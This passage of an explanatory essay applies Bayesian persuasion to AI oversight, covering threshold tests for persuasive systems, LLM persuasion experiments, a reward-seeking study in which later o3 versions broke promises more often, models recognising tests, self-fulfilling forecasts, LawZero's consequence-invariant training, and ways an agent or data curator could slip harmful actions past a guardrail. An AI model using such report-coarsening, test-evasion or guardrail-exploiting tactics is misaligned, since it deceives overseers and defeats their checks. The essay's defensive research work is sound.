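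The first condition is that each action is the listener's best choice, given the evidence that her pattern of choices implies. The second is that no rearrangement of her beliefs, within and across menus, can keep each action as common in each state as it was before while leaving her with only her prior on a menu where she previously received information. Such a rearrangement wouldn't change the persuader's payoff, which depends only on actions and states. But a persuader who gains by informing her must do worse by leaving her at the prior, so if such a rearrangement exists, the original plan can't have been optimal.

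For example, suppose a laboratory's results leave the judge's probability of guilt at either 0.1 or 0.8, and she convicts at 0.5 or above. Whenever the laboratory would have left her at 0.1, it could instead have left her at 0 two thirds of the time and at 0.3, her prior, the rest of the time. She would still acquit in all these cases, and at 0.3 she would have learnt nothing. No persuader who gained from informing her could have chosen the original results.

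Mensch shows that with one menu and a listener who chooses sensibly, data can fail the test only in this way. Full disclosure and the prosecutor's signal both pass, because the judge acquits only at a belief of 0, which no signal can split further. With a single threshold, the test can therefore rule out an optimal persuader but can't show that one exists.

More thresholds make the test stricter, though an odd enough goal may still fit the results. With the honest laboratory, which reports 0 and 0.5 whatever the threshold, the judge convicts 60% of defendants at a threshold of 0.5 and nobody at 0.8. A prosecutor who simply wanted convictions would never accept getting none at 0.8. But a prosecutor who gains 1 point for each innocent person convicted and loses half a point for each guilty one would produce the same verdicts as the laboratory. At 0.5, he can get 30 innocent and 30 guilty people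 convicted in every 100 defendants, for a total of 15 points. At 0.8, each innocent person he gets convicted requires four guilty ones, for a net loss of 1 point, so he prefers no convictions. To rule out such a goal, a tester needs either more thresholds or a reason to think it implausible.

Mensch also considers a more innocent explanation than persuasion: information is costly to gather. A laboratory with a limited budget might run extra tests when the judge demands stronger evidence, so its reports would depend on her threshold. But someone who pays for information to make good decisions shouldn't gather less of it when more is at stake. In one of Mensch's examples, a decision-maker learns everything about a minor choice and nothing about a similar choice with higher stakes, which a persuader's goal can explain but the cost of information can't.

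Mensch has to assume that the sender cares what the listener does. A sender who doesn't care could have produced any reports, so no data could count against that possibility.

### Hiding the threshold

A tester can deliberately make a persuader indifferent in this way. Before each case, the judge draws her threshold at random, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely, and keeps it secret until the report is in. If the report leaves her with a belief of 0.4, the threshold has a 40% chance of being 0.4 or lower, so she convicts with that probability. In general, the chance of conviction equals her belief. Her beliefs average 0.3 under every signal, so the prosecutor can expect convictions in 30% of cases whichever one he chooses.

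| Signal | Convictions, known threshold of 0.5 | Correct verdicts | Convictions, hidden threshold | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Prosecutor's signal | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

On the graph of payoffs against beliefs, the prosecutor now has a straight line, which is already its own concave closure.

The drawback is that the judge makes worse use of weak evidence. With no information, she convicts 30% of defendants at random and is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), whereas she would be right 70% of the time if she acquitted everyone. For a belief b below 0.5, the loss in accuracy is b(1 − 2b). It is never more than 12.5 percentage points, and it disappears when she is certain.

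The loss can be larger when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the guardrail used a hidden random threshold and the system told it nothing, it would let through about 700 of 1,000 actions, 210 of them harmful. On the earlier scale, where one harmful action cancels out four harmless ones, the result would be worth 490 − 840 = −350, compared with 0 for blocking everything. A judge using a random threshold would sometimes have to convict people she thought were probably innocent, which no legal system could accept.

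A random threshold also doesn't make the prosecutor informative. He gets the same 30% from silence as from full disclosure, so any small consideration could decide which he chooses. If writing a detailed report takes effort, he will stay silent. If the developer also scores his reports for accuracy, he will disclose everything, however small the penalty for error, because hiding a case no longer gains him anything.

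An example in Kamenica and Gentzkow shows that a small change in preferences can end indifference. A lobbyist can fund a study to inform a politician, who then sets a policy equal to her best estimate of the ideal one. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the ideal policy and a fixed extreme. If the ideal policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobbyist does best to fund nothing. All studies are equally good for the lobbyist only if the weight is exactly half.

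A tester who knows which verdict the system favours can give it more reason to disclose what it knows. Suppose the judge draws her threshold uniformly between 0.5 and 1. She then never convicts at a belief below 0.5, and at a higher belief b she convicts with probability 2b − 1. The prosecutor's reports of 0.5 now never lead to conviction. He can report 0.8 in 37.5% of cases, and the judge convicts in 60% of those, so he wins 22.5% of all cases. Full disclosure wins him 30%, and no other signal does as well, by Kamenica and Gentzkow's result for payoffs that curve upwards.

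The judge also loses less accuracy with this version. If the prosecutor says nothing, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time, as she would be with a fixed threshold. She loses accuracy only when the evidence is honest but uncertain, because at a belief of 0.8 she convicts 60% of the time instead of always. The equivalent for the guardrail is a hidden threshold between 0 and 0.2, which blocks every action rated above 0.2 and lets through 75% of those honestly rated at 0.05.

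However, the judge's new rule works only against a system that wants convictions. A system that wanted acquittals would do best under this rule by revealing nothing. Drawing the threshold from the whole range between 0 and 1 is less effective against the prosecutor, but it treats both goals alike.

### Language models as persuaders

These tests matter more if AI systems can work out a persuader's strategy and adjust it to the listener. Researchers have begun to study this by having language models play both persuader and listener.

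Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, turned standard examples from the theory, including recommendation letters and courtroom arguments, into conversations. In the recommendation letter example, a professor reads a description of a student and writes a letter, and an employer reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student. An algorithm searches for good strategies by adjusting the language models' prompts, for instance by changing how much detail the professor gives about the student. It repeatedly looks for each side's best reply to the other's strategy until neither side can improve. Li and colleagues report that the results match the classic theory in simple cases. This shows that language models can carry out a persuader's strategy in ordinary prose, but it is weaker evidence that a model would find the strategy unaided, because the algorithm worked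 out much of the strategy.

Their method also tells the listener how the sender chooses its messages. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader instead explains in the conversation how its messages depend on the facts, so the listener has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* measured how far models could move a listener's opinion on 475 disputed claims. The listener, a small Llama model, rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader's goal was to move the rating towards support.

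| Persuader | Average gain after one message | Average gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Reinforcement learning also raised the three-round gain of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.21 to 0.38. The improvement carried over to a Mistral listener not used in training, where the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67.

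These gains probably don't come from Bayesian persuasion. If opinions on the scale rise roughly in proportion to belief, true messages can't raise the average opinion of rational listeners whose priors are right. The average rise of 1.27 points looks more like the crude reporter's success with trusting readers than the prosecutor's success with the judge. The martingale test would have a good chance of detecting such a rise.

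The study looked for adaptation. Gains were generally larger when the listener started with medium or high confidence in the claim, and larger models repeated themselves less from one message to the next. The researchers interpret the second result as adaptive disclosure, but a model can vary its wording without changing how much it reveals. They varied the listener's starting beliefs and the model acting as listener, but not what the listener stood to gain or lose from each choice. It remains to be tested whether a model coarsens its reports differently for a listener with a threshold of 0.8 than for one with a threshold of 0.5.

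### Changing what a model believes about its reward

The closest existing experiment concerns a different goal. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks such as programming, and an automatic grader scores the results. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

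Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one programming style and users favour another; in the other copy's, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate what they read. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader favours, the grader's supposed preference must be influencing it.

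Changing both preferences at once is essential. In earlier attempts, the researchers changed only one, and models treated the changed preference as shared by everyone else, so a model that switched styles might have done so to please its users.

The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

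They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The change was much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

In a second experiment, on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task.

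| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the late version looks more honest than the early one, so a tester who saw only that column would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a tester who sees the prosecutor's reports at only one threshold may mistake them for an honest laboratory's.

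Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one programming task, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

A tester could look for a persuader in the same way, by training one copy of a system on documents that describe a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 and another on documents that give the threshold as 0.05. If the two copies gave different risk estimates for the same actions, that would suggest the threshold was influencing them. Matching estimates would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled what they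 had read. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the documents were badly designed. Their evidence on how training changes a model also comes from a single training run, and most of their tasks were short.

### Goals that these tests miss

Some goals give a system no reason to change what it discloses when the threshold changes. A prosecutor who wants the guilty convicted and the innocent acquitted will disclose everything at any threshold. So will a system that is open now to earn trust it plans to use later. A persuader whose interests are exactly opposed to the listener's will disclose nothing at any threshold, and the tester may mistake it for a system that knows nothing.

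These tests also miss fixed habits. Suppose training against a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 has taught a system to rate many harmful actions just under 0.2, but the system doesn't keep track of the threshold. If a tester lowers the threshold to 0.05, the system gives the same ratings and the guardrail blocks all of these actions. The tester sees no adaptation, yet the habit will get harmful actions approved whenever the threshold is 0.2. As with the thermostat, the tester could train new copies against different thresholds and compare them, but that takes far more work than asking a question twice. Consequence-invariance, the formal requirement that training not favour one equally likely future over another, applies to the training process itself.

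The tester may also vary the wrong thing. A system whose goal is to keep users reading may have nothing to gain from what they decide, so changing their thresholds would not affect its behavior. Kenton and colleagues note that their method depends on which variables the tester includes. If the tester leaves out the outcome an agent is pursuing, the method will label an earlier step as the goal.

A hidden goal may affect a system's reports in only a few cases. If the prosecutor persuades in 1% of cases and discloses everything in the rest, comparing the share of defendants he clears at each threshold would take about 650,000 cases per threshold. Asking about each case twice, once at each threshold, would give an 80% chance of seeing a report change with about 270 cases, provided that an honest system would give the same answer both times.

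The most serious difficulty is that a capable system may recognise the test and hide its goal. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models treated a conflict between grader and users as a test. One model decided to side with the users because it thought the grader would reward that. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic also monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that it was paying attention to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

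Changing a model's beliefs through training documents makes the test harder to spot than stating a threshold in the prompt. But Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether this will keep working, because more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

A judge can also vary the threshold in ordinary operation, so that there is no separate test to recognise. Suppose the judge uses 0.5 in half of all real cases and 0.8 in the other half, announces which one applies, and keeps every report for comparison. A prosecutor who adapted to the threshold would get 48.75% of defendants convicted on average, but the judge could see from the records that he had adapted. To avoid detection, he has to use the same signal at both thresholds. His best choice is then a signal that produces posteriors of 0 and 0.8, which gets 37.5% convicted and reduces his gain over full disclosure from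 18.75 percentage points to 7.5. If the judge's thresholds were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, his best unchanging signal would be full disclosure.

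## Constraints on how the system is trained

If a persuader uses the same signal at every threshold, a tester has nothing to compare, and a capable persuader may recognise the test. Developers can instead try to stop a goal from forming. Bengio and colleagues take this approach with LawZero's Predictor. Their main constraint, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that favours a Predictor because of the effects its answers have once people see them.

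The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. Each training run uses a fixed set of records. If developers later see what a forecast led to, they can add that observation to the records for the next run, but can't use it to grade the current run.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that rises or falls by 1 at each step. Before each step, the Predictor publishes the chance of a rise. Any published chance between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true chance. Anything lower has the same effect as 1/4, and anything higher the same effect as 3/4. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the wrong way for this, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

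Suppose the number starts at 0 and the Predictor favours 10. It publishes 3/4 when the number is below 10, 1/4 when it is above 10, and 1/2 when it is 10. After 100 steps, the number is within 2 of 10 in 96% of runs. If the Predictor always published 1/2, the number would be within 2 of 10 in 15% of runs.

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the number rises three quarters of the time after a forecast of 3/4. They also pass the martingale test. At the start, the Predictor can truthfully give a 96% probability that the number will end within 2 of 10, and its later reports on that claim will average 96%. For the 50th step, it reports about 1/2 at the start and then either 1/4 or 3/4, about equally often, just before the step.

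Unlike the prosecutor, who changes what the judge knows about a fact that is already settled, this Predictor changes the fact and then reports it accurately. A tester could detect the steering by publishing 1/2 as the forecast in a random half of the runs and comparing the number's final values between the two halves, but could not detect it from the forecasts alone.

A system can learn to steer even if nobody rewards it for reaching 10. Suppose developers grade published forecasts by their squared error. A forecast of 1/2 has an average error of 0.25 per step, while a forecast of 1/4 or 3/4 has an average error of only 0.1875, because it makes the outcome easier to predict. A company that tested two versions for a month and kept the more accurate one would tend to keep a version that steers the number. Consequence-invariance rules out that comparison, although it looks like ordinary quality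 control.

### Relabelling equally likely futures

The formal definition uses symmetry. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two identical suppliers wins a contract. If we swap heads with tails and swap the two suppliers' later fortunes, the resulting set of futures is just as likely as the original. A Predictor with no stake in the result should therefore give supplier A the same chance of bankruptcy after heads as it gives supplier B after tails.

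In general, a relabelling σ matches each possible world with another that has the same past, and it never changes the prior probability of an event, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E). The definition then covers predictors, objectives and training processes:

- A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x) for every relabelling σ and every question about y given x.
- A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), where σQ answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question.
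- A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as it is to turn Q into Q′.

The exact Bayesian posterior satisfies the condition for predictors. Write D for the training records. They belong to the past, so relabelling leaves them unchanged and σD = D. Therefore

P₀(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and σD) / P₀(σx and σD) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P₀(y | x, D)

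The middle step holds because σ preserves prior probabilities.

A Predictor that answers every question with the same number also satisfies the invariance condition, so meeting it doesn't guarantee informative answers. Most real Predictors will fail the condition because a network with random starting weights makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only the objective and the training process to be invariant.

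They argue that this rules out rewarding a Predictor for its effects. Suppose an objective scored one of two equally accurate Predictors higher because it brought about a favoured future. Swapping that future with its equally likely counterpart would reverse the ranking, but an invariant objective must rank the Predictors the same way before and after the swap.

To prove a violation of invariance, a tester would have to find a relabelling that preserves the whole prior and also moves the events in question. This is possible for a toy example but much harder for the real world, so Bengio and colleagues don't offer invariance as a practical test.

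In the example of the rising and falling number, one such relabelling is a mirror. It turns every rise into a fall and every forecast q into 1 − q. It preserves the prior if all forecasts are equally likely beforehand, which Bengio and colleagues assume. An invariant Predictor must then obey the rule

Q(rise, when the number is z) = 1 − Q(rise, when the number is −z)

The Predictor that favours 10 breaks the rule because it publishes 3/4 at both 3 and −3. The table shows where the number is after 100 steps under this and other policies, counting anything within 2 as "near".

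| Forecasting policy | Near −10 | Near 0 | Near 10 | Obeys the mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always publishes 1/2 | 15% | 24% | 15% | Yes |
| Pushes towards 10 | 0% | 0% | 96% | No |
| Pushes towards 0 | 0% | 96% | 0% | Yes |
| Pushes towards whichever of −10 and 10 is nearer | 48% | 0% | 48% | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the rule allows a push towards 0. It also allows the policy in the last row, which drives the number to one extreme or the other without favouring either. A system with the goal of polarising its readers, regardless of which side each of them took, would behave similarly.

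More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the example, the number moves around a circle and starts from a random position. Every rotation of the circle is then a valid relabelling, so an invariant Predictor can't favour any position.

Real goals often concern outcomes that have no equally likely counterpart. If a guardrail is 70% likely to approve an action and 30% likely to block it, a relabelling cannot swap approval and blocking, because it must preserve prior probabilities. The mirror argument then gives no protection against a Predictor that favours approval. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they do not analyse how many there are.

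Symmetry also doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking the Predictor only hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely a rise would be if it published 0.6. When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, someone can choose between them without considering the consequences, for example by taking the least committal one, which here would be 1/2. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the Scaffold, the code around the Predictor, which may also select the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, as long as the rule is explicit and audited. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to the hypothetical questions is an open problem.

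### No push on average and no influence at all

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues drew a similar distinction for agents that learn their goal while they act, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process "unriggable" if nothing the agent does changes the goal it can expect to learn. The expected goal is then a martingale. They call a process "uninfluenceable" if the learned goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change.

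A game of chess illustrates the difference between the two. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

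Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess game shows that an unriggable process can still be influenced. The martingale test corresponds to unriggability, the weaker condition, because it detects only a push on average. Consequence-invariance is closer to uninfluenceability, because it tries to stop a Predictor's effects from changing what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues also propose a remedy that resembles LawZero's hypothetical questions. An agent could pursue the goal that its designers would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent could still forge a note from them, but this would give it no information about what they would have written.

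### What these constraints do about persuasion

The persuader in the guardrail example merges cases without changing any facts. The training objective is the constraint that works directly against this merging, because its only minimum is the exact posterior, and reporting that posterior amounts to full disclosure.

If the objective is squared error, each hidden harmful action adds 0.8 points of error. A Predictor whose average error on guardrail questions is within 0.001 points of the minimum can therefore hide only about one harmful action in every 1,000 proposed. LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety reinforce each other holds in this case.

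The limit depends on how well the system is trained on questions about harm. If 1% of training questions concern harm and all of the excess error falls on them, an average excess error of 0.001 across all questions allows an average of 0.1 on the questions about harm, which is enough to hide 125 harmful actions in every 1,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require questions about harm to have at least a fixed share of the weight in training.

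The Predictor has no memory between queries, and someone else decides what to ask and when. Both features of the design reduce its control over disclosure, so it can't time its news like the employer with the email beep, or end a hearing like the prosecutor. But it doesn't need memory to merge cases, or to steer the rising and falling number, where the current value shows which way to push. Some memory may also return if the Scaffold includes earlier queries in the context of a new one.

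The other feature is that the Predictor must always return a number, so it can't mislead anyone by withholding an answer. The Scaffold may withhold the Predictor's answer, which can mislead users. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this answer would cause harm at 30%, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

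Because the Predictor estimates harm, it can indirectly choose what users see. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are true, and the Predictor exaggerates the harm of answering 350 of the 700 false ones. Users then see 300 answers of 1, 350 answers of 0 and 350 refusals. If they ignore the refusals and keep their prior of 0.3 for those claims, their average belief rises to 0.405.

A tester who counts refusals can detect this drift, but checking the estimates behind it is harder, because there will never be a record of how much harm a withheld answer would have caused. An auditor with access to the withheld answers would see that they were all 0. But an honest guardrail can also withhold one answer more often than the other, since it should withhold toxin recipes that work more often than ones that don't.

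In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Bengio described another reason for withholding an answer. The system would estimate how reliable each of its probabilities was and decline to answer when the reliability was too low. This protects users from confident mistakes, but it also gives the system a second estimate that can determine which answers users see.

### Choosing the data

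The curator of the training records can act as the persuader before training begins. For example, if 174 of the 300 harmful actions use a certain method, the curator can file them in one broad category with the 700 harmless actions and report only that category's overall rate of harm. The curator lists the other 126 harmful actions individually.

Given those records, the correct posterior for any action in the broad category is 174/874, or 19.9%. A Predictor that reports this figure has no training error, is calibrated, and satisfies consequence-invariance, because every exact posterior does. It also has no goal, yet the guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 still approves 874 actions, 174 of them harmful, just as it does with the persuader.

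Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data adversarially, and they place such attacks outside the scope of their analysis. They think such a selection would be difficult to make and very unlikely to happen by accident.

Parts of Bengio and colleagues' design help against other kinds of selection. The posterior accounts for how each record entered the dataset, so in principle it can allow for missing unfavourable records, as a judge who knows the prosecutor's rule allows for his silence. Attributing claims to their sources also limits the damage from false records. But neither measure can recover a distinction that the records never contained. They also require the data to become fully informative as the number of records grows, which would eventually reveal the harmful method, but a real, finite dataset may not reveal it.

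The curator might be an AI system. Bengio warned in the interview that AI systems used for AI research could help future versions escape control by planting backdoors in the code they write. A system that filtered training data could influence its successors without writing any faulty code.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. The exact posterior is the judge of how much the harm rises. Their theorem says that at any step of training

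P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous within any narrow band of training error, when the network's weights are still random before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times what it was before training, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

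The argument depends mostly on the assumption that C_bad is small. If one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous before training and training multiplies that share by 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If training multiplies it by a trillion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small factor, because it removes any direct signal towards dangerous Predictors. But danger could still correlate by accident with something training does respond to. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations by checking whether gradients or other quantities available during training can predict which of several equally accurate Predictors are dangerous.

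R_shell also has to be small. It looked tiny in the mental-health chatbot example because the 10,000 errors were treated as independent, but a single flaw, such as misunderstanding one concept, could cause all of them. If one Predictor in a million had that flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million. The persuader's rule for the guardrail is also simple, although it affects hundreds of answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect training error.

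Measuring R_shell directly is impractical. Networks with random weights almost never predict well, so sampling them would provide little information about the low-error bands where a finished Predictor would fall. The adversarial search that Bengio and colleagues suggest could show that a claimed value is too low but could never confirm it.

They also have to assume that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail, because many small risks that the guardrail accepts individually could add up. Checking this assumption would help with badly chosen data. The posterior in the previous example gives each approved action a 19.9% chance of being harmful, so it correctly predicts about 174 harmful approvals. A limit on total harm would flag that number even though every action is under the threshold.

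### Objections and replies

An online commenter on the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected that several models of the world might fit the data equally well. A very capable system could choose any of them and give consistent answers, and humans might not be able to tell that it was choosing.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system would average over such theories. Suppose two equally likely theories put the risk of an action at 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the action. This answers the objection for an exact posterior. But an imperfect Predictor could give the first theory a weight of 65%, which would lower the estimated risk to 0.175 and get the action approved. Checking the Predictor against the data wouldn't reveal the error, because both theories fit the data equally well and their equal weights come only from the prior.

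The same commenter thought that the proposal separated agents from predictors too sharply, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. Another participant, who had posted the paper's summary, replied that the danger is a matter of degree and grows as training depends more on outcomes, measures them over longer periods, and involves tighter feedback between the system and the world. On that view, consequence-invariant training is safer than reinforcement learning even if it doesn't make goals impossible.

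Another objection is that a goal could hide in parts of the network that never appear in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem. They reply that a dangerous goal would still have to cause coordinated errors in the Predictor's answers. The argument therefore depends again on the two factors in the bound.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats LawZero's design as one layer of protection that complements checks on the whole system. In the paper's example, the guardrail checks a software patch that an AI agent has proposed. Bengio said in the interview that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could look for proposals that the guardrail would misjudge. He proposes rejecting questions on which the Predictor has low confidence in its estimate.

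That answer deals with errors, but an agent can also exploit a guardrail that makes no errors. If the agent writes the description of the patch, it can leave out the detail that distinguishes a harmful patch from four harmless ones. The Predictor would then correctly report a risk of 0.2, no matter how its developers trained it.
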